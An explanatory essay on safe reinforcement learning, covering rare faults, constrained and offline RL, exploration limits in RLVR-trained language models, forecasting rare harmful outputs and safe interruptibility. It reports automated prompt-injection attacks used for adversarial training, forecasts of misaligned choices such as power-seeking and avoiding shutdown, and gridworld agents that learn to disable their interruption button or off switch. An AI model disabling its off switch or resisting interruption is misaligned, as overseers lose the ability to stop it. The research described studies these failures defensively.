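Faults are now much too frequent, which distorts the value of Normal. For an agent that always stops, Normal is worth 9.99 in reality but only 9.17 in the simulator. Frank and colleagues correct this by weighting the targets with importance sampling. A step from Normal to Fault gets a weight of 0.001/0.1 = 0.01, and a step that stays in Normal gets 0.999/0.9 = 1.11. The targets are then right on average. Transitions out of Fault need no weights, because their probabilities are the same in the simulator as in reality.

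The algorithm also adjusts the simulated probability of rare events as it learns, sampling them more often the more they contribute to the values. Frank and colleagues tested it on a simulated telecommunications network between ten cities, where a broken link leaves traffic undelivered at great expense. Each link's true failure rate was about once in 1,460 days, and the algorithm settled on simulating a failure about once in 54 days. Its value estimate for a fixed policy for building links converged quickly, whereas the estimate from ordinary sampling fluctuated widely and took much longer to reach the same value.

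These experiments evaluated a fixed policy and didn't search for a better one. The method also requires the designer to know which event matters and how probable it really is. It doesn't help with kinds of faults that the simulator doesn't include.

A simpler alternative is to start some episodes in Fault. A Q-learning table needs no correction for this, because the starting state doesn't affect any target. With a neural network, the extra Faults also change which states the network fits best, which helps in Fault but may increase errors elsewhere. The designer still has to know about Fault and be able to put the machine there. A search for failures can find starting states that nobody thought of, provided it can reach the dangerous states. Uesato and colleagues suggest adding the failures that their predictor finds to the training data.

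### Training against an opponent

In adversarial training, an opponent chooses some of the situations and earns reward when the agent fails. An opponent that could trigger faults would learn to do so as long as the agent kept choosing "continue", and the agent would soon have plenty of experience of Fault. The designer must give the opponent a way to cause Fault, but doesn't have to identify it as the problem.

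*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest published example, in which OpenAI trained an attacker to find prompt injections, texts that get a language model to disregard the instructions it should follow. The attacker earned reward for successful attacks, and the defending models earned it for resisting them and completing their original tasks. In a controlled comparison, a small defender became more robust when its attacker also learned than when the attacker stayed fixed.

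With a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training the attacker against many defenders made its attacks more varied. Tseng and colleagues had suggested, but not tested, a varied population of opponents for Go programs, and this result from a very different field supports their idea.

OpenAI then used the attacker's prompts to train its model GPT-5.6. The model resisted 95.9% of attacks in one hard class, compared with 5.2% for the earlier GPT-5.1, though some of the gain may come from other differences between the two models. On attacks and kinds of task that OpenAI had kept out of training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89%. Wallace and colleagues write that robustness "remains far from solved".

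The main limit of adversarial training is that the agent defends less well against unfamiliar attacks than familiar ones, which is also why KataGo's defences failed. The training gives the agent experience of the failures its opponent finds, and the agent has to generalise to all others.

### A budget for harm

Constrained reinforcement learning keeps harm separate from reward. Every step has a cost c as well as a reward r, and the agent should

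maximise E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] subject to E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d

where d is the safety budget. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, use this model, called a constrained Markov decision process. No amount of reward can make up for exceeding the budget, so the designer doesn't have to decide how many units of reward an accident is worth.

However, the constraint limits an average, so it can miss rare states just as an average score does. Suppose each −100 in the fault example has a cost of 1 and nothing else has a cost. If the agent starts in Normal and always continues in Fault, its expected discounted cost is about 0.0009, which is within a limit of 0.001. If it starts in Fault, the cost is about 0.1, a hundred times the limit. To protect against the wrong choice in Fault, the designer would need a separate limit for that state. Wendl and colleagues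 list constraints over particular states as an open problem for their method.

### Pessimism about poorly covered actions

Sometimes an agent has to learn from a fixed set of recordings and can't collect more. This is called offline reinforcement learning. Optimism, which helps an agent that can explore, does harm here, because nothing corrects an overestimate and the greedy policy selects the very actions whose values are too high. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore contrasts optimism with pessimism, which subtracts an allowance for uncertainty from each estimate:

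estimated value = estimated reward + estimated future value − uncertainty

Suppose a log of the machine contains 60 Faults. The operator stopped 57 times, earning 0, and continued three times, earning +1 each time. "Continue" therefore has the higher average reward. But suppose the agent subtracts 90/√n from each average, where n is the number of records of that action. This is the same quantity that was added earlier as an exploration bonus. "Continue" then scores 1 − 52 = −51 and "stop" scores 0 − 12 = −12, so the agent stops.

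This also explains why the data need to cover only one good policy. Let L(a) be the pessimistic estimate for action a, and assume that it is never above the true value. If the agent picks the action â with the highest L, then for any other action a,

true value of â ≥ L(â) ≥ L(a) = true value of a − underestimate of a

The agent therefore loses at most the amount by which it underestimates the best action. The other actions can be poorly covered by the data, since uncertainty only lowers their estimates. Without pessimism, a single badly covered action can look best by luck, so the data must cover all of them. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) extends this to whole policies, showing that the learned policy can do about as well as any policy that the data cover well, even if the best one isn't among them. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang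 and Wang, 2020) proves that, when rewards and transitions are linear in known features, pessimism is about as good as any method can be with the given data.

The drawback is that the agent rejects good actions that have too few records. In the same log, "reset" has a true average of +4, but the agent would need about 32 records with that average before it chose "reset" over "stop".

Counting records isn't practical when a network has to generalise over states. Conservative Q-learning, which Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, introduced, doesn't need counts. Besides fitting the targets, training minimises

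w × (average Q-value of the policy's actions − average Q-value of the recorded actions)

where w is a weight that the designer chooses. With a table, this lowers the estimate for each action by w(μ/b − 1), where μ is the probability that the current policy takes the action and b is the action's share of the records in that state. In the log above, b is 0.05 for "continue". With w = 0.5 and a softmax policy, learning settles where the policy continues in a quarter of Faults, five times as often as the operator did. This lowers the estimate for "continue" by 0.5 × (5 − 1) = 2, to −1. The estimate for "stop" rises slightly, to 0.1, so the greedy policy stops. (These figures leave out the future value that both actions share.)

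Kumar and colleagues proved that, with a large enough w, the learned value of a policy doesn't exceed its true value in the states the data contain. On many benchmarks, their method achieved two to five times the final return of earlier methods. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) mixed expert and random recordings for two simulated walking robots and found that the method performed worse as the share of random data rose.

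States missing from the data are a more basic problem. Kumar and colleagues note that the policy may still encounter such states in use, and their guarantee doesn't cover those states. A stronger penalty on everything unfamiliar would help an agent that can avoid unfamiliar states, but it wouldn't help in the fault example, because the machine enters Fault by chance. If the log contained no Faults, both actions in that state would be equally unfamiliar, and pessimism would give no reason to prefer "stop".

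### Safeguards in use

A safeguard can also leave the learned values unchanged and prevent the agent from acting on them. One approach estimates the agent's uncertainty and hands control to a simpler policy when it is high. Wendl and colleagues measure uncertainty by training several networks and comparing their predictions. Large disagreement suggests that the data don't determine the answer.

This assumes that the networks' predictions differ wherever they might be wrong, which is not always true. In the thermometer example, every straight line that exactly fits the cool and warm machine predicts +6 for "continue" in an overheating one, so an ensemble of such lines would all give the same value, which is off by 106. KataGo's estimated chance of winning was just as misleading before it lost a ring, so a fallback that relied on that estimate would have taken over too late.

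A shield is a program that checks every action against a formal specification and blocks those that could violate it. With the rule "never continue in Fault", the agent in the fault example would be safe from the first step, whatever its Q-values. Unlike a learned estimate, the rule applies in states the agent has never visited. But someone has to write the right rule, and the sensors have to recognise a Fault. To prevent dangers several steps ahead, the shield also needs a model of what each action can lead to. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, point out that an agent that knows the exact safety constraint doesn't need to learn what to avoid, but that full knowledge may not be available in practice.

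Other safeguards control when a new policy may replace an old one. In 2015 Philip Thomas and colleagues proposed estimating the new policy's return from recordings of the old one, calculating a lower confidence limit on that return, and accepting the new policy only if the limit is high enough. This assumes that future situations will resemble the recorded ones, and that the recordings include the actions the new policy would take.

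A rule that compares average returns correctly can still accept a policy that makes an error in a rare state. If a new policy gained 0.02 per step in Normal but switched from "stop" to "continue" in Fault, which loses only 0.0091 per step, it would be better on average. With enough data, the rule would accept it.

Under SPIBB (safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping), the new policy may change how often it takes an action in a given state only if the data contain enough records of that action in that state. Otherwise it copies the old policy. If the required number were 20 and the data contained three records of "continue" in Fault, the agent would continue there as often as before. The agent would also follow the old policy in states absent from the data, so the method assumes that the old policy was acceptable there. In environments where no state occurs twice, the method also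 needs a way to count similar situations.

### How can an agent learn what is disastrous without trying it?

An agent can't keep trying every action, as Q-learning's convergence proof requires, if one of the actions destroys it. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell", in which one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent can't tell in advance which is which, so no algorithm can do better than guess. An agent that tries an action may be stuck with low reward, and one that tries neither gives up the high reward.

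Most theory avoids the problem by assuming that the agent can recover from any mistake, for instance because each episode starts afresh. Where that assumption fails, the agent needs another source of information, such as a simulator, a person or a policy already known to be safe.

#### Simulation and known safe policies

In a simulator, an agent can make fatal mistakes without doing damage, but what it learns may be wrong for the real environment. Wendl and colleagues' algorithm SOOPER addresses this mismatch. It starts with a cautious policy, which may come from a simulator or recorded data, and falls back on it while learning a better one.

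Before each action, the algorithm adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the agent takes this action and then follows the cautious policy. The estimate includes a penalty wherever the networks' predictions differ. If the total is below the budget d, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, it switches to the cautious policy. As data accumulate, the predictions differ less, and the agent can enter regions that the cautious policy would avoid.

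The agent does most of its learning in a model built from its own data. An episode in the model ends as soon as the cautious policy would have to take over, and the agent then receives as its reward a pessimistic estimate of what that policy would earn from then on. The agent therefore learns to avoid a takeover whenever it can safely earn more by itself. It also receives a bonus for visiting uncertain parts of the model, so it explores optimistically within the limits that the pessimistic estimate sets.

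Wendl and colleagues tried this on a small remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The cautious policy came from a simulator, and training continued on the real car. Over five repetitions, the final policy earned on average about twice the reward of the cautious one, and the car met the safety constraint throughout training. SOOPER also stayed within the budget every time in five simulated tasks whose dynamics differed from those the cautious policy had trained on.

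The proof shows that the constraint holds in every training episode with high probability. It assumes that the cautious policy is safe, that the true dynamics lie within the model's range of plausible dynamics, and that dynamics, rewards and costs change between states no faster than a known rate. The last assumption rules out abrupt changes, such as an unexpected cliff edge. As in any constrained problem of this kind, the guarantee applies to expected cost, so it could still permit a severe error in a state as rare as Fault.

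#### Asking a person

A person can also supply the missing knowledge by intervening. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes a method from 2018 in which a human at first blocks the agent's catastrophic actions, and the agent receives a negative reward for each one. A program trained on these interventions later replaces the human. This is slow when dangers are rare. An agent that prefers "continue" enters Fault about ten times in 10,000 steps, so a person would have to watch a million steps to provide 1,000 examples.

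Recent work tries to make each intervention more useful. *GAINS* (2026), which uses human interventions to train robots, estimates the whole range of possible returns for several candidate actions and prefers those whose bad outcomes are least bad. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) criticises earlier methods that let a learned expert intervene for mostly assessing the danger of the car's situation, neglecting the risk of the agent's next action, and often using a fixed threshold for intervening.

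The agent can also decide when to ask for help. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, proved that, in general, an agent that doesn't constantly ask its mentor for help is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues avoid this result by adding the assumption that what the agent learns in one state also applies to similar states, though less reliably the more they differ. Their agent asks for help when a state is unlike those it knows. They proved that how often it asks and its average loss per step relative to the mentor both go to zero, even if some mistakes are irreversible and the agent is never reset.

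Progress can be extremely slow when it takes many dimensions to describe a state. The bound on the total loss over T steps grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions. To halve the bound on the average loss per step, the agent needs 2^(2n+2) times as many steps, which is 16 times as many for n = 1 and about four million times as many for n = 10.

#### Doing nothing

Liaw and Plaut study what an agent without a mentor can achieve if it can always abstain. In their model, the agent sees a situation and either does nothing, for a reward of 0, or follows an existing policy. That policy works in familiar situations, but elsewhere its reward can be arbitrarily negative. The policy's reward never exceeds 1 and changes by at most L for each unit of distance between situations.

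They first show that caution is necessary. If very unfamiliar situations are common enough, an agent that always acts in the first round, however unfamiliar the situation is, can have an infinite expected loss. Many standard algorithms do this because they begin by trying every action once.

Caution can also fail. Suppose L = 1 and the agent faces 1,000 situations, all at a distance of 1,000 from anything familiar. Acting might earn +1 every time, or it might earn 1 − 1,000 = −999. If the agent acts even once, it loses at least 999 in the second case. If it never acts, it misses out on 1,000 in the first. The agent learns nothing by abstaining, so no algorithm can guarantee that the average loss per round goes to zero when the distance grows along with the number of rounds.

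Between these extremes, Liaw and Plaut give an algorithm that acts only within a trusted region around familiar situations, and only where its data don't already show that acting is harmful. Its average loss goes to zero if the situations are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. The bound again worsens exponentially with the number of dimensions, and Liaw and Plaut consider it most meaningful when there are few dimensions.

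## Do the same limits apply to language models trained by reinforcement learning?

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It is a policy whose state is the prompt plus the text written so far, and whose action is the next token. Developers first train a base model to predict existing text. Many then apply reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model answers problems in mathematics or programming. A checking program gives a reward of 1 if the final answer is right or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise.

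The convergence proofs for Q-learning don't cover this training, which mostly uses policy gradient methods such as PPO instead. A common one, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), samples a group of answers to the same prompt and gives each answer the advantage

(reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

GRPO then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one answer in eight is correct, its advantage is +2.65, and each wrong answer gets −0.38. GRPO uses the rewards of completed answers, so it avoids errors from bootstrapping and from taking a maximum over noisy estimates.

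Training a language model by reinforcement learning still depends on exploration, which here means sampling answers. Yue, Chen and colleagues point out in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) that policy gradient methods learn only from answers that the current model generates. If GRPO samples eight answers to a question, for example, and all of them are wrong, each answer's reward equals the average and GRPO learns nothing from them.

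### How likely is the model to find a rare answer?

In principle, exploration never stops. As Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, explain, the model gives every token a positive probability, and therefore also every answer of finite length. But suppose the base model gives the correct answer to a problem with probability 10⁻⁶. The chance of seeing it at least once in 1,000 samples is

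1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.001

or 0.1%. An even chance takes about 693,000 samples. A run that takes eight samples per prompt and goes through its prompts 20 times has only 160 samples for each.

Training on other prompts also changes the model's probabilities, which can make a rare answer likely enough to be sampled. Suppose the answer requires 20 correct decisions, and the base model gets each one right half the time. The probability of the whole answer is then about 10⁻⁶. If training on easier problems raises the success rate to 70% per decision, the probability of the whole answer rises to 0.7²⁰ ≈ 0.0008, and 1,000 samples have a 55% chance of including it.

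Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, tie the cost of exploration to the base model. In their setting, the optimal policy maximises the average reward minus w times a measure of how far the policy has moved from the base model. They define a coverage coefficient,

C = max (probability under the optimal policy / probability under the base model)

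with the maximum over all prompts and responses. Like the concentrability coefficient, it compares what a good policy does with what the source of the data provides. In the example with a single correct answer at 10⁻⁶, C is about a million for w = 0.05. For w = 0.1 it is only about 21,500, but the penalty is then so strong that even the optimal policy gives the correct answer just 2% of the time.

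Foster and colleagues proved that any algorithm that explores by sampling from the model needs at least about

min(C, e^(R/w))

samples in the worst case, where R is the largest possible reward. Deliberate exploration can greatly reduce the number of answers that need a reward, which matters when a person has to judge each one. It can't remove the need to generate about C samples. Under further assumptions, exploring token by token replaces C with the corresponding ratio for single tokens. In the example with 20 decisions, that ratio would be about 2 instead of a million, because the learner can go back to a partial answer and try another continuation.

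The proof covers policies that are linear in fixed features, which are much simpler than a full neural network. This simplification may be less drastic than it looks, because *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2026) found that a linear approximation around the base model often describes an RLVR-trained model well.

### Does training add abilities or sharpen existing ones?

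If answers with negligible probability are almost never rewarded, RLVR might only make a model more reliable at what it can already do. To test this, Yue and colleagues used pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. For a problem that the model solves with probability p per sample,

pass@k = 1 − (1−p)ᵏ

With k = 1 this is ordinary accuracy. With a large k, it shows whether the model can solve the problem at all in a realistic number of attempts. The two can move in opposite directions, as in this invented test with two problems:

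| | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Success per sample, problem A | 30% | 90% |
| Success per sample, problem B | 2% | 0.01% |
| Average pass@1 | 16% | 45% |
| Average pass@256 | 99.7% | 51% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, using models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better at k = 1, but the base models overtook them as k grew. In mathematics, this typically happened at tens or hundreds of samples. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. During one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Yue and colleagues conclude that current RLVR doesn't create new ways of reasoning. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers, did extend what the model could solve. This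 fits the exploration argument, since distillation supplies answers that the model would rarely find on its own.

#### Is pass@k a fair measure?

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) object that pass@k counts lucky guesses. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one. Wen and colleagues therefore count a correct answer only if another language model judges the reasoning correct too. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model beat its base model at every k up to 1,024.

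However, guessing can't explain the whole pattern, because the pattern also appears in programming, where code is very unlikely to pass all its tests by luck. Yue and colleagues also read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 problems it answered correctly, and the trained model for 23 of 25. These checks are small, and the larger comparison by Wen and colleagues relies on an automated judge.

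#### Longer training

Another objection is that earlier training runs were too short and too narrow. In 2025, Mingjie Liu and colleagues introduced ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), which trains a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer and includes measures to keep its answers varied. They argued that RLVR can substantially extend a model's reasoning in areas where the base model is weak.

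Wu and colleagues, four of whom had also worked on ProRL, tested its models on 3,404 questions with at least 1,024 samples each. ProRL's second version solved 48 questions that the base model never solved, but never solved 175 that the base model did. Some of these changes are due to chance. A model with a success rate of 1 in 4,096 has only a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 4,096 attempts. But chance alone should produce about as many gains as losses.

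The results varied widely between tasks. On one set of graph-colouring problems, ProRL raised single-attempt accuracy from 12% to 96%, yet both it and the base model solved every problem within 2,048 attempts. In a task about counting legs, ProRL solved 28% of problems with one attempt, compared with 4% for the base model, but with 1,024 attempts it solved 30%, compared with 40%. On three other tasks, ProRL stayed ahead up to the largest number of attempts, which supports its developers' claim for at least some kinds of problem.

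#### Gains that the average hides

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model may have learned something new even if its pass@256 falls. If one of eight training samples is correct, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and pass@256 is then almost exactly 1. Further training on that problem can hardly raise it, but still makes the model's answers less varied. In the paper's experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, training from the fifth to the twentieth pass through the data raised average pass@1 on two benchmarks only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while average pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

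They also tracked problems the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, and some became solvable during training. This alone is weak evidence, because a problem with a 0.1% success rate has a 23% chance of being solved in another 256 attempts without any learning. Their second experiment is more convincing. When they trained only on problems with no correct answer among the eight samples, pass@256 rose above the base model's on both difficult benchmarks they tested.

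GRPO provides no training signal when all eight sampled answers are wrong, so this method gives each of them a negative signal. As those answers become less likely, others become more likely, possibly including a correct one. The model may already be able to solve some of these problems, since a model with a 5% success rate fails eight times in a row 66% of the time.

Chen and colleagues turned this into a training method that gives most weight to unsolved problems. It matched or exceeded the base model's pass@256 on all four benchmarks, but on three of them the gains were only 0.4, 0.2 and 0 points. On the fourth, AIME 2025, it gained 10 points, or three problems out of 30. The method prevents most of the usual loss, but there is little evidence that it adds many new solutions.

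#### Where the dispute stands

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that reinforcement learning extended what a model could solve, measured by pass@128, only under two conditions. Pre-training had to leave the model room to improve on the task, and the training problems had to be at the edge of what it could do. This agrees with the sampling argument, since the model already solves easy problems and almost never samples a correct answer to problems far beyond its reach.

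Nguyen and colleagues reproduced the findings of both sides of the dispute in a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. They first trained a network on data in which some digits were common and others rare, then trained it further with GRPO. GRPO training on common digits reduced pass@k. Training on rare digits raised it at first, but pass@k later fell because the network forgot the common ones. They found a similar pattern in language models, where training on hard problems did most to extend what the model could solve, but long training on them could damage performance on easy ones.

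Nguyen and colleagues still described the question as under debate in 2026. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, attributes many of the apparent contradictions to differences in how well the base model already fits the task. The evidence best supports the view that standard training on familiar mathematics mainly sharpens existing abilities and often loses some rare solutions, while training on problems just within reach can add new abilities. The main comparisons use models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they don't settle what much larger models can gain from more extensive training.

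### Why does exploration shrink during training?

The variety of a model's choices has a standard measure, entropy. For options with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

A choice between two equally likely tokens has an entropy of 0.69 nats. If one token has a probability of 99%, the entropy is only 0.06 nats, and the model rarely tries the other.

In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied 11 models from four families and found that entropy falls sharply early in training unless the developer intervenes. According to a June 2025 summary of the paper, entropy fell by 73% in the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, and the models made 76% of their eventual gain in the same period.

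Entropy falls because the model samples its likely answers most often and so reinforces them most. Suppose it has two correct methods for a problem and uses method A 60% of the time and method B 10% of the time. The remaining 30% of its answers are wrong, so the average reward is 0.7. In a simple softmax policy, each update changes an option's score on average in proportion to

probability × (reward − average reward)

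The product is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 for A and 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 for B, so A becomes even more likely relative to B, although both are correct. Rewarding an unlikely answer can instead raise entropy, but Cui and colleagues found that reinforcing likely choices had the larger effect throughout training.

They also fitted the relation between entropy H and test performance R with the formula

R = −a e^H + b

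where a and b are constants for a given model and data set. Performance rises as entropy falls, and when H reaches 0, performance reaches its ceiling of b − a. An ε-greedy agent keeps exploring at whatever rate its designer sets, but here exploration runs down as a by-product of learning.

The ceiling doesn't apply to every training method. Cui and colleagues proposed KL-Cov, which restrains the updates for the small share of tokens that reduce entropy most. *Recipe* (2025), a page for users of the training library verl, reports that KL-Cov kept entropy more than ten times as high as ordinary GRPO did once GRPO's entropy had levelled off. KL-Cov also raised the average score over seven benchmarks from 38.6 to 40.6 for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 45.8 to 52.2 for a 32-billion-parameter one. These scores don't show whether the models could solve more problems when given many attempts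 at each.

Entropy isn't a complete measure of exploration either. Yue and colleagues made a trained model's sampling more random until its entropy matched the base model's, but its pass@k was still lower than the base model's. Wu and colleagues found models whose choice of tokens became more varied during training while their final answers became less varied. Such a model may phrase its reasoning in many ways and still reach the same wrong answer.

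Low entropy can also make a model's confidence misleading. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that confidence matched accuracy less well in models that had lost more entropy.

### Rare responses in a billion queries

Limited sampling also makes training less likely to correct rare harmful responses. The experiment by Chen and colleagues used about 7,500 problems, with eight samples per problem and 20 passes, or about 1.2 million samples in all. In a training run of that size, a harmful response with a probability of 10⁻⁷ per query has an 11% chance of appearing at all, so training usually could not penalise it directly. The response would appear about 100 times in a billion queries after release. A developer would need about 30 million queries without a failure to rule out such a rate by ordinary testing.

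*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tries to predict such failures from much smaller tests. Its method relies on a query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the query produces a harmful response. A query can have a measurable elicitation probability even if the harmful response never appears in the test. A tester can estimate this probability by sampling many responses to the same query or, for one specific response, calculate it directly from the probabilities the model gives each token.

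Most queries have a very low elicitation probability, and a few with high probabilities often account for much of the risk. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues assume, based on extreme value statistics, that −ln Q(n) falls as a power of n. They fit this relation to the ten highest probabilities in the test and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

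Suppose the most dangerous 1% of queries have elicitation probabilities above 10⁻⁶ and the most dangerous 0.1% have ones above 10⁻⁴. When n grows tenfold, −ln Q(n) falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If that pattern continues, the next two values are 6.1 and 4.1. The forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries is therefore

e^(−4.1) ≈ 0.017

or about 1.7%, although a test of 1,000 queries would probably have produced no harmful response.

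#### How accurate were the forecasts?

Jones and colleagues first tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000.

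The remaining forecasts could be far off, since the average error over all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the queries' scores instead of only the highest ones, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the method of Jones and colleagues. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

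The worst single query doesn't determine the total risk. If query i has elicitation probability pᵢ, the chance of at least one harmful response is

1 − (1−p₁)(1−p₂)…(1−pₙ)

which can be high even if every pᵢ is small. For example, 100,000 queries with a probability of 0.00003 each have a 95% chance of producing at least one. Forecasts of this total from 1,000 test queries were off by 1.3 orders of magnitude on average.

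Most of these experiments measured the probability of one exact sentence. In a smaller and more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled complete responses and checked them for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. The method then correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half.

They also tested for misaligned actions, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. They varied the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives the model, and asked the model to choose between two actions. The forecast for the highest probability of choosing the misaligned action was off by 0.05 on average. The average error was 0.14 when no prompt in the small test had made that action the more likely choice, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. The model may also act differently in open-ended use than it does in artificial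 two-option questions.

The forecasts covered at most 1,000 times as many queries as the tests. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion is a millionfold increase, and nobody can easily check whether the same relation still holds over that range. Jones and colleagues also drew the test queries and the later ones from the same source. In actual use, people may ask about new subjects or adapt their requests after each refusal, so a response that was rare in testing can become much more common.

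## Which arguments about AI safety depend on convergence?

A trained agent has explored only part of its environment for a limited time. Some arguments about AI safety treat it as if it were the optimal agent in the convergence proofs, which can make it look safer or more dangerous than it is, depending on the argument.

### Can an operator interrupt an agent without teaching it to resist?

Suppose a robot earns more for carrying boxes in from outside a warehouse than for sorting boxes inside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it in. This makes outdoor work less rewarding, so the robot may learn to stay inside. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) uses this example to introduce a wider problem. An agent that learns from interruptions may come to seek them or to avoid them, for instance by disabling its off switch.

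"Safely Interruptible Agents" treats an interruption as a temporary change of policy. When the operator presses the button, the agent follows a fixed interruption policy, such as stepping back from a cliff, and its records look as if it had chosen those actions itself. Q-learning can use these records without bias because it is off-policy and leaves the forced actions out of its targets. Sarsa includes them, so interruptions affect its estimates.

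Orseau and Armstrong show the difference with a two-state example where γ = 0.5. In state 1, the agent can stay for a reward of 0.9 or go to state 2 for a reward of 1. In state 2 it can earn 1 again, but half the time the operator interrupts it there and it earns 0 for that step. Without interruptions, going is worth 1/(1−0.5) = 2. With them it is worth less than 1.75, while staying in state 1 forever is worth 0.9/(1−0.5) = 1.8. Sarsa therefore learns to stay in state 1, where nobody interrupts it, while Q-learning still learns to go to state 2. A small change to Sarsa fixes this by computing its target with an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced one.

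The proof for Q-learning still requires infinitely many updates of every state-action pair, and an operator who always intervenes can prevent them. If the operator forces "stop" in every Fault, the entry for "continue" keeps its starting value. If that value is too high, the greedy policy continues as soon as nobody intervenes. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let the button fail at random. It works with a probability θ that approaches 1 over time. One schedule that preserves infinite exploration sets, at the nth visit to a state,

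ε = c/√n and θ = 1 − c′/√n

where c and c′ are constants above 0 and at most 1. Take c = c′ = 1 and an operator who presses the button in every Fault. An agent that prefers "stop" then takes "continue" in the nth Fault with probability 1/(2n). These probabilities have an infinite sum, so exploration never ends. But in the first 1,000 Faults, which take about a million steps, the agent tries "continue" only 3.7 times on average, while the button fails about 62 times. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which extends the idea to several agents, also rules out constant interruption during learning.

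Orseau and Armstrong prove that any bias from interruptions disappears in the limit, so that the agent eventually acts as if nobody would ever interrupt it again, but they don't say how long this takes. After finite training, an agent that overestimates the value of the route past its off switch may disable the switch by mistake, although it has nothing to gain. Their theorem also doesn't cover neural networks, and they leave open whether policy-search methods can easily be made interruptible. This matters because developers mostly use policy gradients, a policy-search method, for the reinforcement learning stage of a language model's training.

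"Safely Interruptible Agents" also proves a weaker version, about average performance, for an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic computable environment. This counters the claim that a sufficiently intelligent agent must resist being shut down. But the idealised agent is uncomputable, so nobody can build it. Under the schedule in the proof, its button would also still fail about 7% of the time after a million steps.

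#### What happened in experiments

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) tested two deep learning agents on a small grid. The path to the goal led through a cell where, half the time, an interruption held the agent until the end of the episode. The agent could switch the interruptions off by taking a detour over a button. After a million training steps, A2C, an on-policy method, learned to use the button, while Rainbow, an off-policy extension of DQN, ignored it. These results exclude the worst quarter of the training runs.

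Rainbow's indifference to interruption depended on a change Leike and colleagues made to the program, so that it stored the action the interruption imposed, not the one the agent had proposed. Without this change, the records would have shown the agent trying to move on and failing, as if something in the environment had blocked it, and Q-learning learns to avoid such obstacles.

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, showed that whether a method is on-policy or off-policy doesn't determine whether it ignores interruptions, since the repaired version of Sarsa is on-policy and also ignores them. In their off-switch test, Q-learning and the repaired Sarsa mostly left the switch alone after 100 million steps, while ordinary Sarsa disabled it. Yet individual runs of the repaired Sarsa fluctuated between the two strategies, probably because its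 step size was constant, which violates a condition of the convergence theorem.

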